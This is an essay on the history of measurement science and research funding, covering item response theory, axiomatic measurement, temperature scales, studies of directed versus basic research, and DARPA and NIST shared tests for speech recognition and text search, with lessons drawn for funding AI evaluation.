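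Rasch's problem came from the testing work, but he had studied under Fisher in London in the 1930s and used Fisher's concept of a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown quantity. In Rasch's model, a person's total score is a sufficient statistic for their ability. Lord could draw on the methods for scaling test questions that the psychologist Louis Thurstone had published in the 1920s.

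### Michell on the question that testers skipped

Item response theory assumes that ability is a quantity, like length, so that a gain of one unit means the same anywhere on the scale. The psychologist Joel Michell objects that nobody seriously tested this assumption. People's abilities might only have an order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were.

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that psychologists could have asked from the start whether the attributes they measure are quantities. In 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions a quantity has to meet, three years before Charles Spearman's paper on general intelligence, from which Michell dates the field. Psychologists left Hölder's work out of their training. After 1946 many adopted S. S. Stevens's definition of measurement as "the assignment of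 numerals to objects or events according to ...". By that definition any scoring rule counts as measurement, so researchers need not ask whether an attribute is a quantity. Michell doesn't mind researchers making an untested assumption if they say so. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, reserves the word "pathology" for cases where a field accepts a hypothesis without serious testing and then ignores or disguises the omission.

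One of Michell's explanations is pressure to be useful. Spearman lamented that psychology had failed as an applied science, and the army, schools and industry wanted tests that they could call measurements. This supports funding theory separately, because testers with customers waiting have little reason to ask whether their product rests on a mistake. A similar omission could easily occur in AI evaluation, where a buyer might assume that a model whose "reasoning score" rises from 60 to 70 has improved as much as one whose score rises from 70 to 80.

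Michell's own history weakens that support, though. He thinks psychologists wanted to measure things largely because they believed every real science does. They made the same assumption in psychophysics, the study of sensation, which by his account had little practical importance. Research grants made the problem worse after the Second World War, since psychologists used elaborate statistics partly to look rigorous to the funding agencies. A separate grant would have freed a theorist from pressure from customers, but not from the pressure to impress the agencies.

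Followers of Rasch reply, in *Scientific Measurement*, that his model tests whether responses depend on the variable of interest instead of assuming it, so a tester can learn from responses that don't fit that something is wrong. Michell answers that testers usually discard the questions that fit badly and keep the rest. Dropping the worst 40 of 100 questions shows that 60 questions can fit a model, which is weak evidence about the structure of ability. This seems a fair criticism of the practice but a weaker one of the model, because a tester could fix the questions in advance and report the failures. Many uses also require only a ranking. A buyer choosing the better of two AI models doesn't need equal units, but one deciding whether an improvement is worth an extra $100,000 might.

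### Cliff and the revolution that never happened

Mathematical psychologists eventually worked out how to test whether an attribute is a quantity. Their axiomatic measurement theory specifies what must be true of comparisons between things before numbers can represent them. The comparisons are simple for mass. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) gives the example of a pan balance. The balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and putting two objects in one pan shows how masses combine. Two people's abilities can't be compared or combined this way.

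In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to manage without combining anything, using only the order of the results. Suppose Ben does at least as well on question X as Ann does on question Y, and Cara does at least as well on Y as Ben does on Z. If performance depends on the sum of a person's ability and a question's easiness, then

Ben + X ≥ Ann + Y

Cara + Y ≥ Ben + Z

Adding the two lines and cancelling Ben and Y leaves Cara + X ≥ Ann + Z. So if the model is right, Cara must do at least as well on X as Ann does on Z, which a tester can check. If she does worse, ability and easiness do not add up as they do in the model.

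This was an answer to Michell's question, but most testers ignored it. In a 1992 article in *Psychological Science*, the psychologist Norman Cliff called it the revolution that never happened. He blamed, among other things, mathematics that few psychologists could follow and a shortage of striking results to persuade them it was worth the effort. The axioms also dealt poorly with error. If Cara succeeds on 60 of 100 attempts and Ann on 62, the order contradicts the prediction, but the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so the contradiction may be due to chance. Meanwhile, new statistical software seemed to offer results without these difficulties.

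Cliff's account supports those who want theory tied to use. Axiomatic theorists faced little practical pressure, and their deep answer did little for test makers. A customer who needed to use the theory might have insisted much earlier that it account for error. Patrick Suppes, one of the theory's founders, regretted in *Measurement Problems of Theory and Application* that its literature was becoming isolated from other sciences. But the theory was less isolated than this may suggest. Rizza (2025) defends it against recent critics by pointing to its connections with experimental and theoretical work. In the 1970s, market researchers also adopted a version of Luce and Tukey's method to study how buyers weigh a product's features, though they generally did not test the axioms.

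### Thermometers that corrected their own theory

Michell and Cliff both treat theory and practice as separate activities that failed to connect. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes a case where neither could have come first. A mercury thermometer measures temperature correctly only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check that, we would have to plot its expansion against temperature, which requires a thermometer we already trust. Alcohol would need the same check, and thermometers filled with different fluids can agree at two fixed points but differ by several degrees in between.

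People first trusted simple temperature instruments because the readings roughly matched sensations of hot and cold. They then let the instruments overrule sensation, for example when the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault, whose government wanted better data for steam engines, found a way to compare thermometers without assuming any theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is sound, all instruments of that type should agree. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

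That showed only that air thermometers were consistent. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance. To connect the definition to real instruments, he and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured the slight change in temperature with ordinary thermometers. From the results they calculated how far an air thermometer's readings differ from the absolute scale. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from a standard they can't fully justify and use it to build a better one, which may then correct the original.

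AI evaluators could work in a similar way. They might accept a benchmark at first because its rankings roughly match expert judgement, then find that separate versions of it disagree, and use the disagreement to improve their definition of the skill. This needs funding for several rounds of building benchmarks and revising definitions, and a grant that ends with the benchmark or the definition would cover only half a round.

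### What the successes leave out

| Case | Who paid | Pressing problem | Existing theory | General result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosset's *t*-test | Guinness | Short series of brewing experiments | Theory of errors, Pearson's statistics | Inference from small samples |
| Sequential analysis | US wartime research office | Wasted rounds in ordnance tests | Neyman–Pearson testing, staged inspection | Optimal rule for stopping a test |
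| Signal detection theory | US Army | Faint radar signals | Statistical decision theory | Separating discrimination from bias |
| Item response theory | Danish public bodies, a US testing organisation | Comparing scores on different tests | Fisher's statistics, Thurstone's scaling | Separating ability from difficulty |
| Axiomatic measurement | Universities, research grants | Little practical pressure | Hölder's axioms, algebra | Conditions for an attribute to be a quantity |
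| Absolute temperature | French state for Regnault, universities | Data for steam engines, in part | Theory of heat engines | Temperature scale independent of any substance |

The first four rows suggest that practical need produces measurement science, but all four results used existing mathematics (fourth column), some of it from people with no stake in the problem. Practical need seems to have helped people choose the question and apply older theory to it. The table can't show what would have happened if nobody had funded that theory.

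It has a more basic flaw, survivorship bias. In memoranda for the Statistical Research Group, Wald studied where returning aircraft had been hit. The military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes. Wald reasoned that enemy fire fell evenly across the planes, so a part with few holes on returning planes was probably one where a hit brought the plane down. The first four rows are also a sample of successes, since historians write about Gosset because his idea worked. Many brewers, gunners and teachers had urgent measurement problems that led to a quick fix or to nothing.

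Counting successes can mislead even when the history is accurate. Suppose 300 urgent testing projects at $200,000 each led to three general results, while 50 theory grants at $400,000 each led to two. A historian would find more examples from testing, but each general result would have cost $20 million through testing and $10 million through theory. The testing projects would also have solved some immediate problems, which a funder might value more than the general results.

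A fair sample would include problems and projects regardless of whether they succeeded. The Statistical Research Group is a convenient place to begin because it carried out hundreds of analyses, on subjects from rocket fuel to clothing, and only a few had a lasting effect on statistics. A historian could take all of its reports, every statistical report in the Guinness archive from 1900 to 1939, and every grant for measurement theory from a few foundations over similar periods. The historian would ask the same four questions about each, and statisticians who did not know who had funded the work would judge whether it led to a general result.

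Such a study would be worth doing only if it followed each project for decades and had access to private records. A ten-year limit would have counted Fechner and Helmert as failures. Guinness never published Gosset's first report on the subject, from 1904, and the US government kept Wald's sequential theory secret until after the war. Companies have probably never published some general results from practical work, so a sample of published papers would undercount what the testers found.

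## What studies of research funding have found

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to trace new technologies to their sources without relying on famous cases. The Defense Department's study attributed almost nothing to undirected research, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. The National Science Foundation's study traced every innovation it covered to such research. Economists have since made better comparisons, using hundreds of thousands of grants and tens of millions of papers, but they usually judge success by patents and citations.

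### Hindsight and TRACES

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's final report on the military study, covers 20 weapons and other systems, including the Polaris missile, two sea mines and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers spent about three months on each system. They looked for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked, and traced each advance to what the project called an event, a new idea and the work that tested it. They documented 710 events, all from after the Second World War. The project classed about 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly 95% began with a recognised defence need, and only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

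Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, warned readers not to use the findings to value science as a whole. The teams had counted only recent additions to the knowledge that every weapon drew on, and Isenson thought it unlikely that people who didn't know wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. The project also found that directed basic research took about nine years to go from conception to use in a weapon, and that some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study covering 1945 to the 1960s will miss most research that takes 20 years.

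The National Science Foundation responded with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which traced the histories of five innovations, some of them back into the nineteenth century: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memories), and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid to study them. The history of ferrites, for example, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with computers in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events in these histories were "nonmission" research, the foundation's term for work that seeks understanding without special regard to its application.

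TRACES found that 70% of nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of mission-oriented events. If 100 events included 70 nonmission, 20 mission-oriented and 10 later development events, a study that looked back only 20 years would keep 21 of the nonmission events and about 12 of the mission-oriented ones. It would miss most of the undirected research, but the nonmission events would still outnumber the mission-oriented ones. The different periods therefore explain much of the disagreement, but not the whole difference between a large majority and 0.3%.

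Much of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES comes from what each study counted. The Hindsight teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they did not count any science that both had used. They gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted the same as a small improvement to a torpedo. In TRACES, a separate team classified the events for each innovation and had a good deal of discretion, so work on a new material could be technology in one study and nonmission research in the other. Each study's findings also supported the budget of the agency that sponsored it.

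The military study also found that four groups of scientific advances mattered to many of the weapons: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistor technology. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail which problems were holding up design engineers. This less noticed finding fits Pasteur's quadrant quite well and may be more useful to an evaluation funder than either headline figure. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also reported that in a sample of important advances, the successful researchers had typically disagreed with their peers about the approach, moved away and found new funding. Isenson took this as a reason to keep several sources of funding in every field. But the teams studied only research that the armed services had ended up using,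 so their sample has the same survivorship bias as the historical cases.

### What a late result is worth

Lags matter because a result can go out of date before anyone uses it. Suppose a theory project has one chance in ten of producing a result worth 10, six years from now. A use-inspired project has three chances in ten of producing a result worth 3 in two years. The expected payoffs are 1.0 and 0.9, so a patient funder should slightly prefer theory. Now suppose that results lose value at a rate *d* a year while the funder waits, because models and the ways people use them change. The projects are then worth

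theory: 1.0e^(−6*d*)

use-inspired: 0.9e^(−2*d*)

The two projects are worth the same when e^(−4*d*) = 0.9, or when the discount rate *d* is about 2.6% a year. At 15% a year, the theory project is worth 0.41 and the use-inspired one 0.67. With Hindsight's lags of 20 years for undirected research and nine for directed research, the break-even rate would be just under 1%.

This assumes that both kinds of result age at the same rate, which is doubtful. A way of testing this year's chatbots may be obsolete in three years, while a theorem about sampling stays true, although people may stop needing it. If the use-inspired result loses 15% of its value a year, theory is the better choice as long as its results lose less than about 6.8%. Use-inspired research is also supposed to produce general knowledge, so the difference may be small. A funder has to guess both rates, and the guess could easily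 matter more than the choice between a 10% and a 15% chance of success.

### Papers, patents and health grants

Economists can now trace citations on a much larger scale than the Hindsight teams could. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Ahmadpoor and Jones measured the citation distance between 32 million research papers and 4.8 million American patents. A paper cited by a patent is at distance one, and a paper cited by that paper is at distance two. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% connected to a later patent through such a chain, and 61% of the patents connected to an earlier paper. The typical distance was two to four steps.

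This is good evidence that research done with no patent in view is often linked to a later patent by a chain of citations, but weaker evidence that the patent needed the research. Suppose ten later papers cite each paper and patents cite one paper in 100. About 100 papers are then two citations removed from any given paper, and the chance that a patent cites at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, even if the original paper contributed nothing to any invention.

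*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) compared health research grants with different aims. It followed 365,380 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, almost all that the agency funded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 31% produced research that private-sector patents cited. A funder who counted only the researchers' own patents would have missed most of the grants' effect on patenting.

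Software classified a grant as disease-oriented if its abstract contained terms for a disease, and half of the grants met this test. Patents cited research from 35% of the disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others, a small difference. Grants that answered a call for work on a particular problem did about as well as grants for scientists' own ideas. Research that did not focus on patients kept accumulating links to patents on approved drugs after patient-focused research had levelled off, which fits the idea that theoretical work takes longer to produce practical results.

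Li and colleagues found little evidence that basic research is much more or much less productive than applied research. This counts against strong claims for either kind, but it is hard to translate into Stokes's terms because the study groups together grants that mention a disease. That group includes both Pasteur's kind of research, such as a grant to find out how cancer cells evade the immune system, and Edison's, such as a grant to compare two doses of a cancer drug.

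### Energy awards and Air Force contests

ARPA-E is the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA. In *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, Goldstein and Narayanamurti collected the early papers and patents from nearly 4,000 awards that the department made between 2010 and 2015, mostly to businesses and universities. Compared with similar awards from elsewhere in the department, ARPA-E awards had at least five times higher odds of producing both a paper and a patent.

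Five times the odds means slightly less than five times the chance. If 4% of the comparison awards produced both, their odds were 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042. Five times that is 0.208, or a chance of about 17%.

In the version they published in 2018, Goldstein and Narayanamurti concluded that ARPA-E had been highly productive in creating technology while also contributing scientific knowledge. This is the best evidence that a directed programme can pursue invention without giving up discovery, at least where the conditions suit the DARPA model. The study wasn't an experiment, however, and because ARPA-E's managers chose the projects as well as supervising them, a funder who copied only the milestones might not get the same results. The measure also shows only that an award led to a paper and a patent, not whether the paper reported a general finding or described a single battery.

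Directed programmes also differ in how tightly they specify the problem, and the US Air Force's research awards for small businesses offer an unusually good test of whether that matters. The Air Force traditionally gave these awards to firms that answered a specified request. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms proposed their own ideas. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of winning each kind of competition.

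Better firms win more awards, so a simple comparison of winners and losers would mislead. The 2022 draft by Howell and colleagues addresses this with a regression discontinuity within each competition, which compares firms just above and just below the funding cutoff, using administrative data from 2003 to 2019. If judges fund every proposal that scores at least 80, a firm that scored 81 is probably much like one that scored 79, so the award is a likely reason if the first does much better afterwards.

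Winning an open award increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of the firm's technology. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on new technology, but made further defence awards of the same kind more likely. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness itself mattered, and that the better results of open competitions were not just the result of attracting different firms. In a 2021 draft, they reported that winning helped innovation even in conventional competitions when the topic was less specific.

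DARPA's request for a simulated marketplace, with its 90% efficiency target, resembles a conventional solicitation. AIQ falls between conventional and open, since DARPA set a 5% error target for specific problems but let theory teams choose their mathematics. A more open evaluation programme could describe the buyer's problem, such as errors in discharge summaries, and ask applicants to propose both the measure and the method. The Air Force result supports that approach, but it does not show that theory needs its own budget, because the applicants were small firms with products to develop and the findings apply mainly to those near the cutoff.

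### Basic scientists on applied teams

A funder can also bring theory into applied work by paying a theorist to join the team. Kaku, Bito and colleagues (2025) studied what such theorists contribute in *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift*. They had a language model rate about 45,000 abstracts from 0 (most basic) to 1 (most applied), then trained a second model to predict the ratings and used it to score 62 million papers published from 1970 to 2023. They divided scientists into five groups by the average score of their first ten papers and treated the lowest-scoring group as basic scientists.

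Kaku and colleagues matched papers on features such as team size, past performance, seniority, topic and field. Papers that included a basic scientist were 38% more likely to be among the most cited 1%, while including applied scientists made no substantial difference. If the usual chance is 1%, that means about 14 highly cited papers in 1,000 instead of ten. The effect persisted in the more applied part of the literature and was greater in larger teams. The basic scientists also did more of the work of conceiving the research and writing the papers.

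Matching can't rule out that the best applied teams attract the best theorists. The effect was negative in business, economics and the social sciences, which is a warning for AI evaluation because it borrows heavily from the study of human abilities. Kaku and colleagues also found that careers tend to drift from basic to applied work and that newcomers increasingly start with applied work. They infer a shortage of basic scientists. The Bowman committee had a similar worry, but a change in what scientists work on doesn't prove that applied budgets caused it.

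Their findings on patents seem to conflict with the near-tie among health grants. In medicine, patents cited more applied papers less often. In most other fields, they cited moderately basic work most often. Part of the difference must come from the measures, because a paper's score depends on its whole abstract, whereas the earlier study looked for terms such as the name of a disease. The score also places all research on the single line from basic to applied that Stokes rejected. The moderately basic work may well include a lot of use-inspired research, but the score can't separate it from work that seeks little understanding or use.

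### Theory and practice in education grants

*How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* comes closer to separating the groups that Stokes cared about. It links 8,715 NSF education awards from 1990 to 2020 with 84,519 publications, and uses GPT-4 to classify each abstract as practical, theoretical or balanced, where "balanced" means that the proposal explicitly combined the two. It then compares scholars who had received their first award with scholars who would receive one later, which is fairer than comparing winners with people who never won.

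The table gives the estimated changes after an award in two of the four NSF divisions. Research on Learning is more relevant to AI evaluation than the other because its subjects include assessment.

| Division and outcome | Practical | Theoretical | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on Learning: publications a year | +0.078 | +0.077 | +0.141 |
| Research on Learning: citations per paper | −13.1 | −13.9 | −3.9 |
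| Undergraduate Education: publications a year | +0.079 | +0.059 | +0.039 |
| Undergraduate Education: citations per paper | −11.2 | −21.1 | −7.4 |

The researchers judged that balanced projects had the best overall profile, partly because most of their falls in citations were not statistically significant. That reading is generous, because the balanced estimates are much less certain than the practical ones. For citations in Undergraduate Education, the 95% interval for balanced projects runs from −17.3 to +2.6, which includes the estimate of −11.2 for practical projects. The same is true in Research on Learning. In Undergraduate Education, balanced projects also led to the smallest rise in publications.

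The researchers excluded anyone who had received two or more NSF grants, to avoid mixing the effects of several awards. This made statistical sense, but it removed the people most likely to have spent a decade moving between a theory and the classroom. If use-inspired research produces its benefits mainly over several rounds, as it did for thermometers, a study of single awards would underestimate those benefits. The researchers report associations and do not claim that combining theory with practice caused better outcomes.

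### Measurement methods are not patents

All the modern studies measure results by patents, citations, publications, or the spread of new products, partly for convenience. *Beyond Patents*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, found that 11 of the 15 most relevant articles on innovation published in *Management Science* since 2010 relied on patent analysis. Li and colleagues warned that applicants cite papers to meet legal requirements, so a citation may not mean that the research influenced the invention. Citations also don't measure what researchers learned while training on a grant.

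These outcomes suit measurement science less well than they suit drugs or batteries. If Nelson was right about the public domain, patent counts would tend to miss the research that most needs public money.

Citations cause a different problem, because a benchmark's citation count reflects how many people used it, not whether they should have trusted it. Suppose a flawed benchmark gets 3,000 citations because developers report their scores on it, while a paper showing that those scores do not predict failures in hospitals gets 60. A funder who went by citations would pay for another benchmark.

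For evaluation research, the nearest equivalent of an approved drug would be a method that makes predictions more accurate for people who did not invent it. For example, testers might usually misjudge a new model's failure rate in use by 12 percentage points. If a new method cut that error to seven points on models and hospitals that its inventors never saw, the funder would have paid for something general, whether the idea came from a theorem or a failed launch. Measuring this improvement for every award would take deployment records and several years, and the patents and citations that the economists used could not substitute for it.

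## What shared tests did for speech recognition and search

DARPA has already done something close to what a funder of AI evaluation has in mind. From the mid-1980s it paid for tests of speech recognition, and later of text search, and built the research around them. Competing teams worked on shared data, and a neutral party regularly tested their systems with the same scoring rule. This approach, called the common task method, suited DARPA because it had good reason to distrust researchers' own accounts of their progress.

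### After the glamour and deceit

In 1966 John Pierce of Bell Labs wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the National Academy of Sciences. Three years later he published a harsher letter on speech recognition, comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into petrol. "To sell suckers," he wrote, "one uses deceit and offers glamor". According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), Pierce largely ended American funding for computer research on language until about 1986, apart from one attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

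DARPA funded other AI research more generously in those years and checked it lightly. According to a history the agency commissioned, some managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded, and watched the other grantees during presentations for signs such as "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Teams would run their speech recognisers on recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods. Koch and Peterson credit Sears with the idea and Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, with organising the first competition in 1987. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Wayne and calls the emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof". DARPA's record of a March 1987 workshop, where performance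 evaluation and shared data were high on the agenda, still names Sears as programme manager. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think no other sort of programme could have been funded in America at the time.

The National Bureau of Standards, soon to become NIST, supplied the test material and coordinated the tests. In the first competition, a Carnegie Mellon system built on hand-written rules faced a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. Hidden Markov models are statistical models that learn from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. Linguists had derided them as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly in 1987 and decisively the next year against a larger field.

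### Counting wrong words

Suppose a speaker says "the nurse gave him two tablets at noon", and a recogniser writes "nurse gave him too many tablets at noon". A scorer who compared the sentences position by position would find five errors, because the missing first word shifts the next few along. The scorer therefore first aligns the two sentences to make the number of errors as small as possible, and then calculates

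word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of substituted words, *D* the number of deleted words, *I* the number of inserted words and *N* the number of words the speaker said. Here the recogniser has deleted "the", replaced "two" with "too" and inserted "many", so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

The alignment is not always unique. The scorer could equally count "too" as an insertion and "many" as a substitution for "two". The total is still three, but this alignment would mislead an engineer who wants to know which words the system confuses. In *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, Fisher and Fiscus of NIST argued for aligning words by how they sound, which would match "two" with "too".

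The measure counts the missing "the" as heavily as the error that changes the dose. Whether this matters depends on the use, as Sparck Jones (2001), a Cambridge computer scientist, argued in *Automatic language and information processing*. A program that indexes recordings for search discards words like "the", and would index this sentence under "nurse", "tablets" and "noon" despite a 37.5% error rate. A ward that used the transcript as an instruction could harm a patient. Sparck Jones thought researchers had assumed, with little discussion, that better transcription would improve every larger task.

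### Deciding whether one recogniser is better

One speech recogniser may make fewer errors than another by chance. Gillick and Cox (1989) proposed two statistical tests to check for this in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*. The simpler one, McNemar's test, suits systems that recognise words spoken one at a time.

Suppose two recognisers are tested on the same 1,000 separate words. The first gets 80 wrong and the second 60, including 45 that both get wrong. The words on which they agree carry no information about which is better, so the tester looks only at the 50 words that exactly one recogniser got wrong, 35 for the first and 15 for the second. Appalachian State University's *McNemar's Test* therefore describes the method as a sign test in disguise. If the two were equally good, each of the 50 would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least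 this uneven would happen about 0.7% of the time. A tester who ignored the pairing and compared 8% with 6% as if they came from separate sets of words would put the chance at about 8%, and might wrongly conclude that the recognisers were equally good.

The coin-toss argument assumes that errors are independent, but in connected speech they are not. A recogniser that hears "ice cream" as "I scream" makes two errors from one mishearing. Gillick and Cox therefore recommended a matched-pairs test, in which the tester divides the recording into stretches, such as sentences, and finds the difference between the two recognisers' error counts in each. If the second recogniser averages 0.2 fewer errors per sentence over 400 sentences, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.6, the standard error is 1.6/√400 = 0.08. The gap is then 2.5 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur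 by chance about 1% of the time.

*Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets* (Marcus, 1989) soon added versions that also use each recogniser's confidence in its answers, since a system that is right by a wide margin gives more information than one that is barely right.

These tests apply to any two systems that attempt the same items, including two chatbots that answer the same 400 questions. They are also clearly connected to DARPA's programme, because Gillick worked at Dragon Systems, one of the companies at the March 1987 workshop. McNemar, a psychologist, published his test in 1947, so here too a practical need led people to existing mathematics.

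### Judging three quarters of a million documents

In 1990 and 1991 Wayne turned to text search. He asked Donna Harman of NIST to help build a large test collection for DARPA's TIPSTER programme, and Harman suggested releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results. The first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), in 1992, used about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest collection in common use before then.

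To score a search system, a tester needs to know which documents are relevant to each query. If a judge takes 30 seconds per document, checking 750,000 documents for each of 50 queries would take about 150 years of full-time work. TREC used pooling, which Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in Britain in 1975. In pooling, judges read only the documents that at least one competing system ranked near the top, and treat everything else as irrelevant. With 30 systems and the top 100 documents from each, the pool for each query contains at most 3,000 documents. If overlap cuts that to 1,200, the judges need about 500 hours for all 50 queries.

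The pool may miss relevant documents. Suppose a query has 200 relevant documents but only 120 are in the pool. If system A returns 90 of the 120 and system B returns 60, their recall, the share of relevant documents they found, appears to be 75% and 50%. If neither found any of the missing 80, their true recall is 45% and 30%. Both estimates are much too high, but A is still ahead of B. Researchers who re-examined the TREC results found that comparisons between systems appeared reliable but recall was overestimated. They also proposed a way of building pools that would find many more relevant documents for the same effort.

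A new kind of system can still be ranked too low. Suppose system C, which did not contribute to the pool, returns 70 of the 120 relevant documents in the pool and 50 of the 80 the pool missed. Its true recall is 60%, the best of the three, but its measured recall is 58%, which puts it second. A pool is therefore safest when very different methods have contributed to it.

Judges also disagree about what is relevant. NIST answered that a test collection exists to compare systems, so disagreements matter only if they change which system comes out ahead. Other researchers used the TREC results to test the measures. They confirmed the rule of thumb that an experiment needs at least 25 queries and preferably 50. They also found that precision at 30, the share of relevant documents among the first 30, had an average error rate about twice that of average precision, which takes account of the whole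 ranking.

### What $29 million bought

In 2008 NIST commissioned a study of whether TREC had been worth its cost. From 1991 to 2009 the program cost about $29 million in 2009 dollars, plus about $1 million in participants' fees and travel. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) first tried asking researchers what they would have spent without it. Many could not say, because they would have done different research, so the team used contingent valuation, a method from environmental economics in which people put a value on something nobody sells.

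The questions took the form of a bidding game, in which respondents said whether TREC had contributed at least a given dollar amount. For a university group of four researchers who had used TREC for ten years, the opening figure would be about $3.1 million. This is half the cost of their time over the ten years, at about $146,000 a researcher each year, plus a $20,000 annual membership fee for a data library. A respondent who agreed would see $4.3 million next, and one who disagreed would see $1.7 million, and so on until the answer changed.

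Of the 404 respondents, 93 worked in the United States. Rowe and colleagues estimated benefits of $105 million for the American respondents' organisations, and $153 million when they extended the results to others. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefits were $3.35 to $5.07 for each dollar spent.

The ratio probably overstates TREC's benefits. The invitations went out through TREC's mailing list and that of the main society for search researchers, and 91 of the 93 Americans surveyed had used TREC's collections, so the survey included few people who had gained nothing from TREC. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have created anything like TREC by 2009, although the study's interviews suggested that another agency might have done so eventually. If one had started in 2000, only the benefits up to 1999 would be attributable to TREC, about $59 million of the $153 million before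 discounting. The study also acknowledges that the opening figures in a bidding game can influence the answers.

However, the ratio leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents guessed that people could find information on the web about three times as fast in 2009 as in 1999 and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement, which implied up to 3.15 billion hours saved in the United States. Rowe and colleagues sensibly kept that figure out of the ratio because it depends on guesses about both the speedup and TREC's share of it.

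### What lasted

Of the 93 Americans surveyed, 66 had applied TREC's evaluation methods to collections that TREC did not make, which is the survey's best evidence of general knowledge about measurement. Only 13 had cited a TREC paper in a patent filing. The significance tests for speech recognition and the work on pools and numbers of queries also count as general knowledge about measurement.

The same programme led to better products. Eric Brewer built the early search engine Inktomi around a formula from a TREC paper by Berkeley's William Cooper. According to NIST, IBM said that taking part had improved its products. The research system SMART improved by 20% to 25% a year on the original 1992 task. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said that TREC had "revitalized research on information retrieval", but thought that its influence on web search had faded after the early 2000s because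 its collections fell behind the size of the web.

Much of the rest is of little use now. The scores describe systems that nobody runs, and DARPA replaced its first main speech collection after about five years. Sparck Jones wrote in 2001 that search precision had plateaued at 30% to 40%, and that researchers were still obsessed with percentage improvements in average precision. The test also didn't account for what a searcher had already read. If two documents contain nearly the same relevant paragraph, the second counts as another success even though the reader learns almost nothing from it.

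Jack Godfrey, who created speech collections, noticed that systems did much worse on the tasks sponsors cared about than on the standard tests. Researchers learned a lot from the shared tests about whether a comparison between systems was reliable, but much less about whether it predicted anything outside the test.

### The case that shared tests narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson make a broader criticism. They interviewed 45 people across AI research, read archives, and searched for the names of five approaches to AI in about 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues from 1993 to 2018.

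Koch and Peterson begin by acknowledging that the method succeeded. Before 1987, AI researchers had money and freedom but could not agree on what counted as a good theory, and rival schools drifted apart. Shared tests let the field avoid this dispute by rewarding only accuracy on new data. They also gave newcomers a clear task and sponsors a way to judge the results. Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, researchers let outsiders set their agenda. This challenges Polanyi's view that nobody could shape the advance of science from outside.

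They then argue that rewarding one measure eventually crowded out the others. In the 1990s, papers often included a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. Suppose one method reaches 90% with 1,000 examples and another reaches 92% with a million. Learning curves would show this trade-off between accuracy and data, but a table of final scores would only rank the second method higher. Once publication depended on the top score, the safest career move was to enlarge the current best model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that draws on this argument, notes that such tests suit deep learning because its scores rise reliably with scale.

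In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an image recognition contest, by a wide margin. Its design closely resembled a network from 1989, but it was much larger and ran on graphics chips. From 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied while the number on other approaches stayed flat, so the other approaches' share of the growing field shrank. For example, if an approach produces 500 papers a year while the field grows from 5,000 to 10,000, its share falls from 10% to 5%.

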